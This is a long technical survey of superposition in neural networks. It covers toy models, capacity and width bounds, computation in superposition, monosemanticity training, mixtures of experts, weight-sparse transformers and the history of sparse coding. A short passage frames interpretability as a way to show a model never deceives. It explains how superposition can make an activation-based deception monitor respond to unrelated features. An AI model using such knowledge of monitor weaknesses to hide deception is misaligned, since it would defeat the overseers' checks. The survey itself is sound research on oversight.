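| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel one another. The similarity makes sense because the interference term pushes directions apart in much the same way. The networks usually combined several small shapes in separate subspaces at right angles to each other. Features in different shapes therefore don't interfere, which limits how many false signals can add up in one readout.

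The regularity depends on the features being identical. In a pentagon of features with p = 0.05, making one feature rarer let the others move towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer, the pentagon was no longer the best arrangement, and the other four formed two antipodal pairs without it. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance the geometry was partly a peculiarity of their toy model.

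### Features that occur together

Real features are rarely independent, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that always occur together and on features that never do. The one-dimensional example explains most of what they found. Here are the expected errors at p = 0.1 for a dedicated dimension, the antipodal code and a merged code, W = [1/√2, 1/√2], which reads both features as their average:

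| The two features are active | Dedicated | Antipodal | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| Always together | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| Never together | 0.031 | 0 | 0.033 |

Opposite directions are perfect for features that never occur together, and the trained networks used them. For features that always occur together, opposite directions are the worst of the three choices, and the networks gave these features perpendicular directions when there was enough room. With less room, they placed them side by side and sometimes merged them into a single direction. A network with six features in three such pairs kept all six apart in a plane when p was below about 0.05, and merged each pair when p was above about 0.25.

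A larger network had ten dimensions for 20 features, which were split into two groups of ten. The features in each group always occurred together. Their directions were nearly perpendicular within each group, so almost all the overlap was between groups. If real networks do something similar, the features active on a narrow range of inputs may hardly interfere with each other, even though the layer as a whole is in superposition.

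### Computing with shared neurons

The networks so far have no neurons in the strict sense, because their hidden layer applies no nonlinear function. Elhage and colleagues then added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When p was above about 0.5, every neuron represented one feature. As p fell, some neurons became polysemantic, and eventually all of them did. Below about 0.04, each feature had its own pair of neurons, using all ten possible pairs.

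The hidden ReLU only hindered this network. If given a hidden bias, the network would use it to shift all neurons into the positive range, where a ReLU has no effect. So Elhage and colleagues chose a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute value of every feature, with features now ranging from −1 to 1. Two neurons can do this for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Forty neurons can therefore compute 20 absolute values exactly. The researchers gave a network with 40 neurons 100 features of decreasing importance. At p = 0.3, each neuron still handled a single feature. At p = 0.03, a few neurons each handled many unimportant features, and at p = 0.001 every neuron was highly polysemantic. At intermediate values, many neurons had one strong feature and several weak ones. Like many neurons in language models, such a neuron seems to respond to a single feature if one examines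 only its strongest activations.

The weights show one way the network limited interference between features that shared a neuron. Suppose a neuron receives feature a with weight 2 and feature b with weight −½, and its output weights are ½ for a and 2 for b. If b = −1, the neuron's activation is ½, which gives the correct output of 1 for b and a false output of only ¼ for a. If a = 1, the activation is 2, which gives the correct output of 1 for a but a false output of 4 for b. A second neuron strongly inhibits the output for b whenever a is positive, which makes the false output negative, so the final ReLU sets it to zero.

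This was the first sign that networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. But in the absolute-value network, every feature has its own input and output, and only the hidden neurons are shared. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that such a narrow hidden layer makes it hard to distinguish computation in superposition from many computations merely compressed into few neurons.

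Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a similar task. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and it beat a baseline that handles 50 features perfectly and drops the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the network's design had added a linear mixture of the features to the target, and the advantage disappeared when they removed it. With a clean target and squared error, the network handles half the features and drops the rest, as the baseline does. It shared neurons among features only when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim penalised large errors more heavily, for example by raising them to the fourth power. It then used five to seven neurons per feature, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. So whether a network learns to compute in superposition can depend on details of the task and the loss.

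### Adversarial examples

Interference also makes a network vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed very slightly to cause a large error. Superposition makes the readout of a feature depend a little on many other features, so an attacker can change them all slightly and make the effects add up.

Elhage and colleagues tested this with changes a tenth as large as the average input. They calculated the most damaging change directly, because searching for it step by step worked badly when the ReLUs were almost always at zero. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times its original level and closely followed the number of features per dimension. This may be because, for directions of length one and ignoring the ReLU and bias, the largest squared change that an attack of fixed size can cause in a readout is proportional to Σⱼ (Wᵢ ·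 Wⱼ)², which equals 1/Dᵢ.

Training against such attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks 80 per cent as large as the input. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because adversarial examples also have convincing explanations that do not involve it.

### What the paper claimed about real networks

In the toy models, training produces superposition when features are sparse and a nonlinear function can filter out the interference. This proves that training can produce superposition, but not that InceptionV1 or any language model contains it. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

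"Toy Models of Superposition" argued that its models fit what researchers had already seen in real networks. Real layers often contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, as the absolute-value network does at intermediate sparsity. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, which makes sense if high-level features such as floppy ears are rarer than edges. From this the paper guessed that superposition, and the mixture of the two kinds of neuron, would carry over to real networks. It was much less sure about the polygons and about how features moved during training. It also proposed a bolder hypothesis, that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger and sparser ones, and built a research strategy on it.

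The fit with earlier observations is only weak support, because the researchers knew about those observations when they designed the models. The set-up also assumes much of what one would want to test: that separate features exist, that they outnumber the dimensions, that they are mostly independent, and that the network's task is to restore each of them. A real network is trained to predict a label or the next word, and it might do that without preserving most features.

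### Replications and a third solution

The basic results were easy to reproduce. Elhage and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment on the paper, and the web version includes their responses. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the basic plots, the fractional dimensionalities and the sudden jumps of features from one arrangement to another during training. Spencer Becker-Kahn and Marius Hobbhahn replicated other parts. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, reproduced the phase diagrams and found that they look quite different with other activation functions.

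Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, without biases, and found a solution missing from the original analysis. When the features are dense and both are important, the best weights are close to W = [1/√2, 1/√2], the merged code from the table above, even though the features are independent. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime.

For two independent and equally important features, the merged code has an error of p/3 − p²/4, the same as giving one feature its own dimension and setting the other to its mean. A network without biases can only set the lost feature to zero, which raises the error to p/3, so merging is better. McGrath's solution therefore corrects the phase diagram for networks without biases, but does not change the point at which the antipodal code becomes the best option.

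McGrath also found that the loss sometimes has two minima, and that the better one can be harder for training to reach. This could explain the sudden jumps during training. It also means that a phase diagram drawn from trained networks shows the solutions that training found, which may not be the best possible ones.

### Capacity as a budget

Sachan's group published its own analysis a month later. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated dimensions as a budget that a network divides among its features. They defined the capacity of feature i as

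Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

Shi and colleagues point out that a feature's capacity is the same quantity as its dimensionality Dᵢ, with numerator and denominator both multiplied by ‖Wᵢ‖². Each capacity lies between 0 and 1, and their sum cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

Scherlis and colleagues asked how a network should divide its limited capacity among features. In the best division, every feature that gets only part of a dimension must reduce the loss at the same rate for a little more capacity. Otherwise, moving some capacity from one feature to another would lower the loss. If returns diminish, so that the first half of a dimension reduces the loss more than the second half, it is better to split dimensions among several features. If returns increase, it is better to give some features a whole dimension and others nothing. This explains why so many features in the toy models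 had a capacity of exactly 0 or 1.

They worked this out fully for a network whose activation function squares its input. The target is a single number, the sum of vᵢxᵢ² over all features, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

Here k is the kurtosis, the average of x⁴, which is large for features that are usually zero and occasionally far from it. As k grows, the first sum matters more and the interference in the second matters less. When k is at most 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, sharing dimensions doesn't help, and the most important features get one each. When k is above 3, features share dimensions if their importance is between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is a cutoff set by the size of the budget. Features above that range get a full dimension each,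 and features below it get none.

If a feature is active with probability p, and its values when active are uniformly distributed around zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), so features can share dimensions when p is below 0.6. This threshold is close to the 4/7 in the earlier example, even though the task and activation function are different. At p = 0.1 the kurtosis is 18, and features can share dimensions even if one is up to 8.5 times as important as another.

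The two models differ more in how they arrange the features that share dimensions. In the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues, these features form many small groups at right angles to each other, so a suitable rotation would leave each neuron responding to only a few features. In the squaring network, they form one large group, so every neuron mixes many features under any rotation of the layer. A network in superposition may therefore be harder or easier to interpret depending on its architecture as well as its number of features.

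### How wide a layer has to be

Toy models show which arrangements training finds in small cases, but not how many features a layer of a given width could hold at best. Elhage and colleagues took a first answer from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. If at most k of n features are active at once, recovery needs a width of k log(n/k), up to a constant factor.

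If the number of features active at once, k, is fixed, the total number of features can grow exponentially with the width. But in the toy models each feature is active with a fixed probability p, so with n features about pn are active at once, and k grows with n. The required width is then about n · p log(1/p), so the number of features grows only in proportion to the width. Ignoring the constant factor, that allows about 22 features per dimension at p = 0.01 and about 145 at p = 0.001.

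The methods that achieve this are also more powerful than a network layer. They search for the list with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activations, whereas a neuron in the next layer only takes a weighted sum and applies a simple function to it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is that activations are a sum of feature directions. The second, linear accessibility, is that a weighted sum of neurons can recover each feature. Elhage and colleagues had treated the second as following from the first.

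Garg and colleagues proved that accessibility requires considerably more dimensions. To recover each of n features to a fixed accuracy, for every combination of up to k active features, a linear readout needs a width of at least about (k²/log k) · log(n/k), and about k² log n is enough. The upper bound follows because the total interference from k active features stays below ε if no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, and fitting n such directions takes about (k/ε)² log n dimensions. With a million features, going from 10 to 20 active ones roughly doubles the width that compressed sensing needs, but quadruples this upper bound.

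Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout does not help much when, as Garg and colleagues require, the readout must be accurate on every allowed input. The ReLU was decisive in the toy models because they minimise the average error and can therefore fail on rare combinations of features.

Much of the required width is needed only to cover the worst case. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) shows that a width of about k log n is enough if a linear readout only has to work with high probability for a given set of active features. False signals with random signs largely cancel, so k of them add up to roughly √k times the size of one, instead of k times. This figure is probably more relevant for a network that can tolerate occasional errors.

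Garg and colleagues also show that feature directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular to each other. For example, if "cat" has direction (1, 0) and "happy" has direction (1, 1)/√2, the two are only 45° apart. Reading "cat" along (1, −1) and "happy" along (0, √2) still recovers both exactly, because each readout is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. The 2022 toy models used the same matrix for storing and reading features, which ruled out separate readout directions, so their geometry may partly reflect that choice.

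### Storing features and computing them

Computing new features takes far more neurons than storing existing ones. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that receive sparse yes-or-no features and must report whether both features in each of many pairs are present. They proved that computing N of these outputs takes at least about √(N log N) neurons, while storing the N results can take as few as about log N. A layer of m neurons can therefore store exponentially many features but compute at most about m²/log m.

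The proof is a counting argument. N outputs have N! possible orders, and a network that could be set up to produce any of them needs enough information in its weights to specify which one, or about N log N bits. A layer with m neurons has about m² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m² must be at least about N log N. For a million outputs, leaving out constant factors, computing takes about 4,500 neurons and storing takes about 20. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to the limit, with about √N · log N neurons, and makes no errors when at most two inputs are active.

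Shi and colleagues note that the limit applies only to an architecture that must be able to compute any list of pairs, depending on its weights. A network built for one particular set of outputs can be smaller. Hänni and colleagues, for example, found a way to compute all pairs at once. Each neuron receives a random selection of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active only if at least two of its inputs are present. To check for a particular pair, one averages the activations of the neurons connected to both inputs. Other active inputs sometimes activate the same neurons, but if few inputs are active, the average stays close to the right answer.

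Hänni and colleagues also showed that every pair can be read out this way from suitable random networks, without any training. Detecting "cat and car" in a layer with such a readout therefore does not prove that the network learned to compute that combination, or that later layers use it.

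## The case that superposition is the central obstacle, and the move from neurons to a new basis

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition because they wanted to be confident that an AI model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Testing cannot provide that confidence, because a model may behave well on every input tested and badly on others. In 2022 they argued that superposition is an obstacle to the most promising approach they could see, which was to list every feature a model represents.

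### Why a list of features matters

To show that a model never does something, researchers need evidence that covers everything it might do. If each neuron represents one feature, this is fairly easy, because a list of the neurons is also a list of the features. Researchers can then check every feature, including ones they would never have thought to look for.

If features don't line up with neurons but there is no superposition, one can still make a list. The method is to find one meaningful direction, remove it from the activations and search what is left. In the cat-and-car layer, removing the cat direction leaves exactly the car. But Elhage and colleagues point out that this fails with superposition, and the three features in a plane show why. After removing the first direction, (1, 0), only the second coordinate remains:

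(√3/2)(f₂ − f₃).

Features 2 and 3 now point in opposite directions, so removing either removes both. The search ends with two features listed instead of three. Each removal uses up one dimension, so this method can never list more features than the layer has dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues call any method that can list all the features a "solution to superposition", because listing the features makes it possible to recover a larger, imaginary layer with one neuron per feature, and vice versa. Someone who knows every feature's direction can use compressed sensing to work out, with high probability, which few features produced an activation vector. The strengths of those features are the activations of the larger layer. Conversely, someone who has the larger layer can list the features by listing its neurons. This reasoning assumes that the features are sparse and that activation vectors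 are sums of feature directions.

Superposition also makes simpler methods unreliable. Suppose a monitor flags inputs whose activation vectors point in nearly the same direction as those of known deceptive texts. If the model stored five features as directions toward the corners of a regular pentagon, each direction would have a cosine similarity of 0.31 with two others, so the monitor would partly respond to unrelated features.

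A complete list of a model's features would not prove that the model is honest. A model that can follow a crime novel has to represent deception, so researchers should expect to find a feature for it. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested a more subtle claim, that none of the model's deception features take part in certain circuits. Establishing this would require knowing how features connect as well as what they are.

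Elhage and colleagues also considered explaining a model on one narrow kind of input at a time. In their experiment with two groups of ten features in ten dimensions, the directions within each group were nearly perpendicular. Someone who studied only inputs from the first group would find ten directions, label each with one feature, and see no sign of superposition. Those labels would be wrong on inputs from the second group, which uses the same ten dimensions. A safety claim has to hold for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data, so the researchers thought such local explanations were unlikely to be enough.

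### Too many states to inspect

A second argument concerns the number of states a layer can be in. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, the layer would have about 10¹⁵⁴ possible states, and every added neuron would double that number. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality. Bricken and colleagues saw no way to search or understand such a space without breaking it into parts that people can understand separately.

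Features would be such parts, because if the layer's states are combinations of a few thousand features, researchers have a few thousand things to understand instead of 10¹⁵⁴. Chris Olah's note on distributed representations likewise called this decomposition necessary for understanding neural networks. The method that avoided this problem in the attention-only models of 2021 does not work with an MLP layer, so Bricken and colleagues described their one-layer model as in some sense the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand".

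In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hoped that overcoming superposition would help researchers support claims such as "a model will never lie", whereas machine learning usually deals with average performance on familiar data. He thought this might be possible if researchers could also solve scalability, meaning the difficulty of analysing very large models, but he called the idea vague and highly speculative.

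Olah put superposition first because his hopes for scalability depended on solving it. A large model may have too many features for people to study one by one, but features often form families, such as curve detectors for different orientations. In image classifiers with separate branches, similar neurons tend to gather in the same branch. This pattern breaks down in later layers, and Olah thought superposition was the likely reason. Overlapping features interfere least if they rarely occur together, so superposition works best when it combines unrelated features, which hides the families. He also expected that labeling neurons automatically with AI would still require solving superposition.

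### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues described three approaches: train models without superposition, find the feature directions in an ordinary model afterwards, or combine the two. They thought all three would work in toy models but looked very difficult in large language models.

In toy models, one can remove superposition by adding a penalty of λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …) to the loss, where h₁, h₂ and so on are the hidden activations. A feature of strength 1 adds λ to the penalty if it has its own neuron and about 1.41λ if it is spread evenly over two. The model drops features that aren't important enough to offset the penalty, so the loss rises.

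Elhage and colleagues noted that language models contained information about several members of their own group, although those members' names presumably made up far less than a millionth of the training text. If a language model represents a great many features this rare, giving each one its own neuron would make the model much larger.

However, the real constraint is the amount of computation, not the number of neurons. If a model had to do computation only for active neurons, one could replace a neuron that has five meanings with five neurons that have one meaning each. This would add almost no computation, because usually no more than one of the five would be active at a time. Elhage and colleagues therefore still considered it plausible that a competitive model could avoid superposition.

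The second approach leaves the model and its performance untouched. It uses dictionary learning to look for a set of directions, larger than the number of neurons, such that each activation vector is a sum of only a few of them. Elhage and colleagues foresaw four difficulties:

- Nobody knows in advance how many features to look for.
- The features are no longer visible parts of the network, so researchers have to work out how they connect.
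- The calculation is enormous. It might start from a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens and look for a thousand times as many directions as neurons.
- Training a model to avoid superposition makes interference count against overlapping features. After ordinary training, the overlap is already fixed.

The combined approach would first reduce superposition a little and then look for the directions that remain. Elhage and colleagues expected the first small reduction to raise the loss very little, because the loss curve is flat at that point if training has found the amount of superposition that minimises the loss.

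*Toy Models of Superposition* also offered some hope. Superposition appeared abruptly in its toy models, as a phase change, which suggested that every model might have some regime in which superposition is completely absent. Even a weak model without superposition would be useful for research, because researchers would know its features and could check their methods against them.

### Training for one feature per neuron

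Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tried the first approach in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. They used a fixed random matrix to compress 512 sparse features, of which eight were active at a time on average, into 64 numbers. They then trained a network with one hidden layer to recover the features. To test the neurons, they activated each feature on its own and counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of the neuron's total response.

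With 1,024 hidden neurons, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and five had two. Polysemantic neurons therefore gave no advantage in this task. How many a network had depended on which of several equally good solutions training found.

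The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive unless its input is strong enough. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all the biases near −1. At first no neuron was active, so the network could not learn, but they let the biases drift slowly towards zero until neurons began to activate. The networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with about the same loss as before. These networks still had about 65 polysemantic neurons, close to the number of inputs.

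These networks had twice as many neurons as features. With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks performed slightly worse. Wider layers also need more computation. When Jermyn and colleagues randomly left out connections to reduce it, the loss rose so much that ordinary layers performed better with the same amount of computation. The method makes good use of spare neurons, but according to the superposition hypothesis, language models have fewer neurons than features.

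Researchers at Anthropic, the AI company where much of this work took place, also spent a long time on the first approach before giving it up. Bricken and colleagues report that they even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but a single neuron could still have several meanings.

They explained this with a small example. Suppose four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common, never occur together and each determine a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. The loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives to the correct token:

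| The neuron is on for | Loss |
|---|---|
| A only | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

If the neuron responds only to A, the model is certain about A and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. If the neuron has two meanings, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The second option gives the lower loss, even though no directions overlap. Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. Jermyn and colleagues had used squared error, which doesn't necessarily favour polysemantic neurons.

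The example also weakens the first step of the argument for listing features. Removing superposition does not guarantee that each neuron has one meaning, so listing the neurons might still not list the features.

### Mixtures of experts

Other researchers continued with the first approach, partly because language models were already moving toward mixture-of-experts designs. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Neurons for German, for example, need not run on French text. Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition, because they can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation.

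Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson tested this in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), using toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. They compared an ordinary model with models that divided the dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The more experts a model had, the fewer features it stored per dimension. The ordinary model's loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, but the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The comparison put the models with experts at a disadvantage because they used only a fifth or a quarter of their dimensions on each input, whereas the 2022 prediction was about models that use equal amounts of computation.

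Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 language models. They trained simple classifiers, limited to a few neurons, to detect each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of LaTeX code. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often nearly as good as a larger group, but in ordinary models it often did poorly. OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, clearly outperformed an ordinary model from the same family that uses seven billion. Single neurons also did better in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6 per cent of its experts at a time, than in Mixtral-8x7B, which activates 25 per cent.

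This supports the prediction, but the test favoured mixture-of-experts models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues picked the best expert for each concept, which gave these models many more candidates. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. That restriction is reasonable for interpreting an expert, which never processes the other tokens. The results also do not show that most expert neurons have a single meaning, because a neuron that detects one of the 58 concepts well may also respond to something outside the test.

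### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections between neurons. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily share a feature with many others.

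They trained the models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could still do it with every other activation fixed at its average. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

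The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. Removing the few nodes in such circuits severely damaged performance, so the model depends on them.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that it would fail on very long lists, where the average becomes small. The model did fail on them, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

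These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones to reach the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. It also remains difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things, especially in harder tasks. When the researchers checked nodes from the quotation-mark circuit on all kinds of training text, only some had exactly one meaning. A node can therefore look simpler on a narrow task than it is, as the argument against local explanations implies.

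Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also trained one alongside an ordinary model, with maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. They call these results preliminary. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the weights remaining in a sparse model one at a time. Olah and colleagues had found this very hard in 2020 because one weight could stand for 25 connections.

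### From neurons to directions, and who shared the view

The goal of this research changed twice in about three years. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wanted to label the neurons of existing networks and read the weights between them. In 2022, two projects, SoLU and one by Jermyn and colleagues, tried to build networks whose neurons would be easier to label. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was now concentrating on looking for new directions in ordinary models.

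The team still considered it an open question whether superposition exists in real models, and hoped either to find it there or to learn that this approach was wrong. By October, Bricken and colleagues had broken down the activations of their 512 neurons into sets of between 512 and 131,072 directions. The range was wide because nobody knows how many directions a complete list should contain, a difficulty foreseen in 2022.

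The main statements about how important the problem was are these:

| Date | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Olah and colleagues | Polysemantic neurons are a practical obstacle to reading circuits |
| September 2022 | Elhage and colleagues | Superposition is "a clear challenge" to the most promising path to safety claims |
| May 2023 | Olah | Resolving superposition is the focus of present research, and scalability is a further problem |
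| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | The curse of dimensionality is a key challenge, and superposition is "one potential cause" of polysemantic neurons |

All of these come from Olah and his collaborators, mostly at Anthropic, but others were interested in the problem too. In May 2023, Anthropic listed recent work on superposition by researchers elsewhere, including Sharkey, Yun, Gurnee, Lindner, Scherlis and Hobbhahn. The list shows that many people thought the problem worth studying, but not that they considered it the most important one. It also includes work by Jermyn, who was by then a co-author of several of Anthropic's own notes.

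By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters. This was a major effort within the second approach, but people can find such features useful without believing that superposition is the main obstacle. Chaudhari and colleagues called superposition a fundamental challenge in 2025, while Gao and colleagues called it one hypothesised cause of a major difficulty. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as "a hypothesis, not an established fact".

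## Sparse coding of word vectors and transformer activations before 2023

When researchers began looking for feature directions inside trained models, they turned to a method that neuroscientists call sparse coding and computer scientists call dictionary learning. The method is much older than the superposition hypothesis, and others had already been applying it to word vectors for about ten years, usually for reasons unrelated to polysemantic neurons.

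### How dictionary learning works

Sparse coding assumes that each vector in a large collection of activations is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. Elhage and colleagues point out that, unlike compressed sensing, it has to find the directions as well as the weights.

The list of directions d₁, d₂, … is called the dictionary, and the weights c₁, c₂, … for one vector are its coefficients. The method looks for the dictionary and coefficients that make

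‖h − (c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

as small as possible, summed over all the vectors h. The first term is the error in reconstructing h. The second is a penalty on large coefficients, and λ sets how much it counts. The directions may not be longer than one, since otherwise the method could avoid the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients. Many versions also forbid negative coefficients, and some replace the penalty with a limit on how many coefficients may differ from zero.

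The three directions in a plane from the first section show what the penalty does. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the activation vector is (½, √3/2), and many sets of coefficients reconstruct it exactly:

| Coefficients | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 1½, 1½, ½ | 3½ |
| 0, 0, −1 | 1 |

The last row has the smallest penalty but is wrong, because it represents two active features as a negative amount of the third. If coefficients can't be negative, the correct first row has the smallest penalty. The simple ReLU readout in the first section recovered these two features at only half their strength, so searching for the best coefficients can be more accurate than using a single readout.

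The penalty also makes the coefficients slightly too small. With λ = 0.1, the best non-negative coefficients for this vector are 0.9, 0.9 and 0, because shrinking them lowers the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error.

In the example so far, the directions were given. The classic algorithms learn them by starting from a guess and alternating between two steps. First they keep the directions fixed and find the best coefficients for every vector, then they keep the coefficients fixed and adjust the directions to reduce the error.

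Suppose the current guess for one direction is (0.8, 0.6), and this direction alone has to explain the vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0). Ignoring the penalty, the best coefficients are the dot products, 0.8 and 1.6. Given those coefficients, the direction with the smallest error is

(0.8 · (1, 0) + 1.6 · (2, 0)) / (0.8² + 1.6²) = (1.25, 0),

which becomes (1, 0) once scaled back to length one. Here a single round is enough. Real vectors mix several directions, so learning them takes many rounds. Each step has a well-defined best answer, but the two together can settle on different dictionaries from different starting guesses.

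Low reconstruction error is a poor guide to choosing the sparsity penalty λ or the size of the dictionary. With no penalty, any set of directions that spans the space reconstructs every vector perfectly, whether or not the directions mean anything. If the dictionary has as many directions as there are vectors, each vector can have its own direction, which also gives a perfect reconstruction without explaining anything about the vectors.

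### From the visual cortex to word vectors

Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed sparse coding in 1996 to explain why many cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place and angle. They applied it to small patches of nature photographs, and the directions it learned looked much like those edges. This suggested that the cortex represents a scene with a few active cells out of many.

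Olshausen and Field used sparse coding to model neurons' activity as a sparse description of an image. As Elhage and colleagues note, interpretability researchers reverse the neurons' role. They use sparse coding to describe the neurons' activations in an artificial network, and the sparse coefficients belong to features that have no neurons of their own.

Word embeddings were an obvious place to try sparse coding, because their individual coordinates usually mean nothing to a reader. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) credit Brian Murphy and colleagues with showing in 2012 that sparse word vectors have more interpretable dimensions. Faruqui's group converted existing word vectors into longer, sparse ones. They wanted to bring word vectors closer to linguists' descriptions of meaning, which sort words into classes, without using a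 dictionary or any other outside source.

*Arabic Named Entity Recognition using Word Representations* (2018) describes two versions of a sparse coding method, one of which removes negative coefficients. Both require choosing a vector length and two penalties, one on the coefficients and one that keeps the other numbers from growing too large.

Faruqui and colleagues tested the sparse vectors with a word intrusion task. People see several words that score highly on one dimension and one that does not, and try to pick out the intruder. If they can, the dimension probably has a recognisable theme. On this test, the sparse vectors were more interpretable than the originals. Like much of the work on neurons, the task tests the highest-scoring words and provides little evidence about words with middling scores.

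*Word Equations* (2020), which ran Faruqui and colleagues' method with 3,000 dimensions for comparison, wrote each word as a sum of other words and grammatical properties. Every direction therefore had a label and didn't need to be interpreted afterwards. "Carbon" came out as 0.79 of "nitrogen", 0.3 of "fossil" and smaller amounts of "wood", "greenhouse" and others. The labelled terms weren't always meaningful, though. The equation for "reefs" includes sensible terms such as "islands" and "oysters", but also tiny negative amounts of "demon" and "witches".

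### Word senses and atoms of discourse

A word such as "tie" has several meanings but only one vector in a standard word embedding. It can be an article of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that its vector is a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had:

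v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie, clothing) + α₂ v(tie, match) + …

They derived this from a simple model of text, in which a slowly changing topic makes some words more likely than others. The model implies that each sense's weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. If a word had two senses and one was three times as common as the other, the weights would be ¾ and ¼.

To test the prediction on words whose senses they already knew, they picked random pairs of words and replaced every occurrence of either word with a single invented one. They then compared the invented word's vector with the weighted sum of the two original vectors. For GloVe, a standard type of word embedding, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 with either 10 or 1,000 invented words, but fell to 0.77 with 30,000. The relative error rose from 0.29 to 0.51. The weighted sum is therefore a good but far from exact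 approximation of the invented word vector's direction.

Any vector can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, so knowing that a vector is a sum does not reveal its parts. Arora and colleagues solved this by considering all words together. The clothing sense of "tie" should share a direction with "shoe" and "jacket", so they used sparse coding to find about 2,000 directions, called "atoms of discourse", from which to build the whole vocabulary. Each word could use at most five. Because there are far fewer atoms than words, each atom must be shared by many words.

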